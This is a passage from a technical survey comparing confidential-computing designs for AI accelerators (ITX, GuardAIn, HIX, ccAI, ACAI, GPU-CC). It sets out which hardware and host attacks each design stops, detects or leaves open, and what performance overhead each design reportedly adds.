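ITX, which Vaswani and colleagues built into Graphcore's IPU, puts encryption engines between the chip's PCIe connection and its computing cores. Once the IPU enters its trusted mode, the host can no longer read its memory or change its settings. Each owner encrypts its model or data in advance, checks the IPU's attestation report and then sends the key to a security chip on the card. The host handles only ciphertext, so it needs no TEE.

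The additions take up less than 1 percent of the IPU's area and slowed training by less than 5 percent. Training on the protected IPU was up to 17 times as fast as training inside a confidential VM on a CPU alone. But a chip maker has to include the engines when it designs the chip, and Vaswani and colleagues acknowledged that a lot of work remained before ITX could become a product.

GuardAIn shows that new firmware can sometimes be enough. Dhar and colleagues modified the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A, which has general-purpose processor cores that can do the encryption. The host loads an encrypted model and an encrypted prompt, then asks the NPU to start. The NPU proceeds in a fixed order:

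1. It removes the host's access to the memory that holds the model, the prompt and the working data.
2. It checks that the host hasn't changed the list of operations.
3. It decrypts the model and the prompt, and runs the model.
4. It encrypts the answer with the user's key.
5. It erases the prompt and gives the host access to the encrypted answer.

Step 1 must come before the NPU decrypts the weights, because otherwise the host could copy them. The check in step 2 stops an attack in which the host adds an operation that copies part of the model into the answer.

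For Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, GuardAIn generally slowed inference by less than 0.1 percent. Its main limits are that it supports only one tenant and one NPU, while the company's weights need at least five NPUs. Protecting a model split across several NPUs would probably need new encryption hardware, because the links between them carry 60 GB/s, about ten times the fastest encryption speed that Dhar and colleagues measured on the chip. The host can also see the model's structure, though not its weights.

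### Bridging an enclave to an ordinary card

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish accelerators with native support for confidential computing from systems that connect a processor's enclave to an accelerator. HIX is a system of the second kind and runs the GPU's driver in an SGX enclave.

HIX protects an ordinary GPU from a hostile operating system, but the GPU has no protected place to keep a key. Someone who can tap the PCIe link or read the card's memory may be able to get the data or the key that decrypts it. HIX's threat model excludes such attacks. Like a bridge, AWS's approach controls who can reach an ordinary accelerator, but the tenant has to trust AWS's hypervisor to enforce that control.

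### Which attacks each design addresses

The table below compares the main approaches. "Stopped" means the design should make the attack fail. "Detected" means a check should reveal the attack, but someone has to act on the result. "Assumed away" means the designers trust the part under attack or exclude the attack. "Open" means the design leaves a gap its designers haven't excluded.

| Attack | Separate controller (ccAI) | Extended processor TEE (ACAI) | Accelerator alone (ITX, GuardAIn) | Accelerator and confidential VM (GPU-CC) | Bridged enclave (HIX) |
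|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host software reads the accelerator's memory | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Host breaks into the confidential VM or enclave | Assumed away | Assumed away | Stopped | Assumed away | Assumed away |
| Malicious device contacts the accelerator | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Open |
| Host supplies a fake or modified accelerator | Open | Detected | Detected | Detected | Assumed away |
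| Probe on the server's PCIe link | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Assumed away |
| Probe inside the accelerator card or its box | Detected | Assumed away | Assumed away | Assumed away | Assumed away |
| Probe on links between accelerators | Open | Open | Assumed away (ITX); open (GuardAIn) | Assumed away on Hopper; stopped on Blackwell | Assumed away |
| Probe on server memory | Assumed away | Open | Stopped | Assumed away | Assumed away |

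The table has no rows for side channels or denial of service because nearly all these designs exclude them from their threat models. HETEE would probably match ccAI in several rows, but Wang and colleagues depict the PCIe network inside HETEE's platform as trusted.

The accelerator-only designs stop attacks on the confidential VM and on server memory because they don't need either to be secure. The server holds data that the owners encrypted elsewhere with keys the server never receives. This protection applies only while the tenant keeps all its sensitive work on the accelerator. A program on the same server that reads prompts or searches private documents would need its own protection.

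ACAI's entry for server memory is "open" because its threat model includes probes on memory chips, and it relies on Arm's memory encryption to resist them. That encryption is deterministic, which is the weakness that TEE.fail exploits, though nobody has demonstrated the attack on ACAI. GPU-CC is equally exposed on Intel and AMD servers, but its entry is "assumed away" because Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks on memory from their threat models.

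The table lists PCIe probes as "stopped" for GPU-CC based on what the encryption should do. NVIDIA's deployment guidance still excludes physical attacks on the whole system, and outsiders haven't been able to check every message on the path that carries model weights. ACAI's entry in the same row depends on PCIe encryption, and so on fixes for the flaws found in 2025.

ccAI gets "detected" for probes inside its box only if the sensors work and the tenant keeps asking for evidence. Without the chassis, that entry would be "open". Its entry for fake accelerators is "open" because the cards that most need ccAI may have no identity key. For a card that does have one, the controller could check it and the entry would become "detected".

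HIX's entry for malicious devices is "open" because a PCIe switch can pass requests between cards without using the routes that HIX locks. A provider could avoid this by connecting the GPU directly to the processor.

Outsiders have examined GPU-CC on real hardware in some detail. For the research designs, "stopped" rests mainly on their designers' own analysis.

### What the protection costs

The published slowdowns come from very different tests, so they can't rank the designs.

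| Design | Reported slowdown | How the researchers tested it | Hardware or software needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ccAI | 0.05–5.67% | Llama 2 answers on an A100 | A controller for each card and a sealed chassis |
| ITX | Under 5% | Training on a development board | A redesigned accelerator |
| GuardAIn | Under 0.1% for most Llama tests; up to 16% for a small model | Inference on an Ascend 910A | New firmware from the maker |
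| ACAI | 43.5% on average for GPUs; 12.1% for FPGAs | Simulator and an older Arm board | A new Arm processor and a protected card |
| HIX | 26% on average | Emulated system | A modified processor |
| GPU-CC | 1–3% to 62.8% | Llama on an H200; inference on B200s | A recent NVIDIA GPU and a confidential VM |

Reported overheads for GPU-CC vary widely even within one generation. Wang and colleagues cite studies that put the H100's overhead above 20 percent for measures such as response time, but they describe its loss of throughput (work finished per second) as comparable to ccAI's, which ranged from 0.05 to 5.37 percent. Both figures can be right, because a request has to wait while the processor encrypts its data, but the GPU can work on other requests during that wait if many are in progress.

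The percentage overhead also depends on how long each job takes. If confidential mode adds 20 milliseconds to a request, the overhead is 20 percent when the request normally takes 100 milliseconds, but 1 percent when it takes 2 seconds. In Dhar and colleagues' tests of GuardAIn, the overhead for one small model fell from 16.03 percent with 50 input tokens to 0.91 percent with 2,000, because the calculation grew much faster than the encryption work.

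Researchers also choose different baselines. Schambach and colleagues' 62.8 percent on an H200 covers both the confidential VM and the GPU, for one request at a time. Wang and colleagues don't specify whether their unprotected runs also used a confidential VM. If they did, ccAI's figures leave out the VM's overhead. Asad and Grunseid found on Blackwell that software settings also affect the results. Nobody has run ccAI and an H100 in confidential mode side by side on the same model with the same settings. Given these differences, it is risky to conclude that ccAI answers requests faster, as Wang and colleagues' comparison suggests.

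ccAI lets a provider keep its existing accelerators, but the provider must buy a controller for each one and pay for more labour because the sealed chassis slows repairs. Wang and colleagues suggest that accelerator makers could eventually build the controller into their cards, which would reduce the cost and shorten the exposed connection. They don't give a price for the controller or the chassis, so a provider can't yet tell whether protecting an old A100 this way would be cheaper than replacing it.
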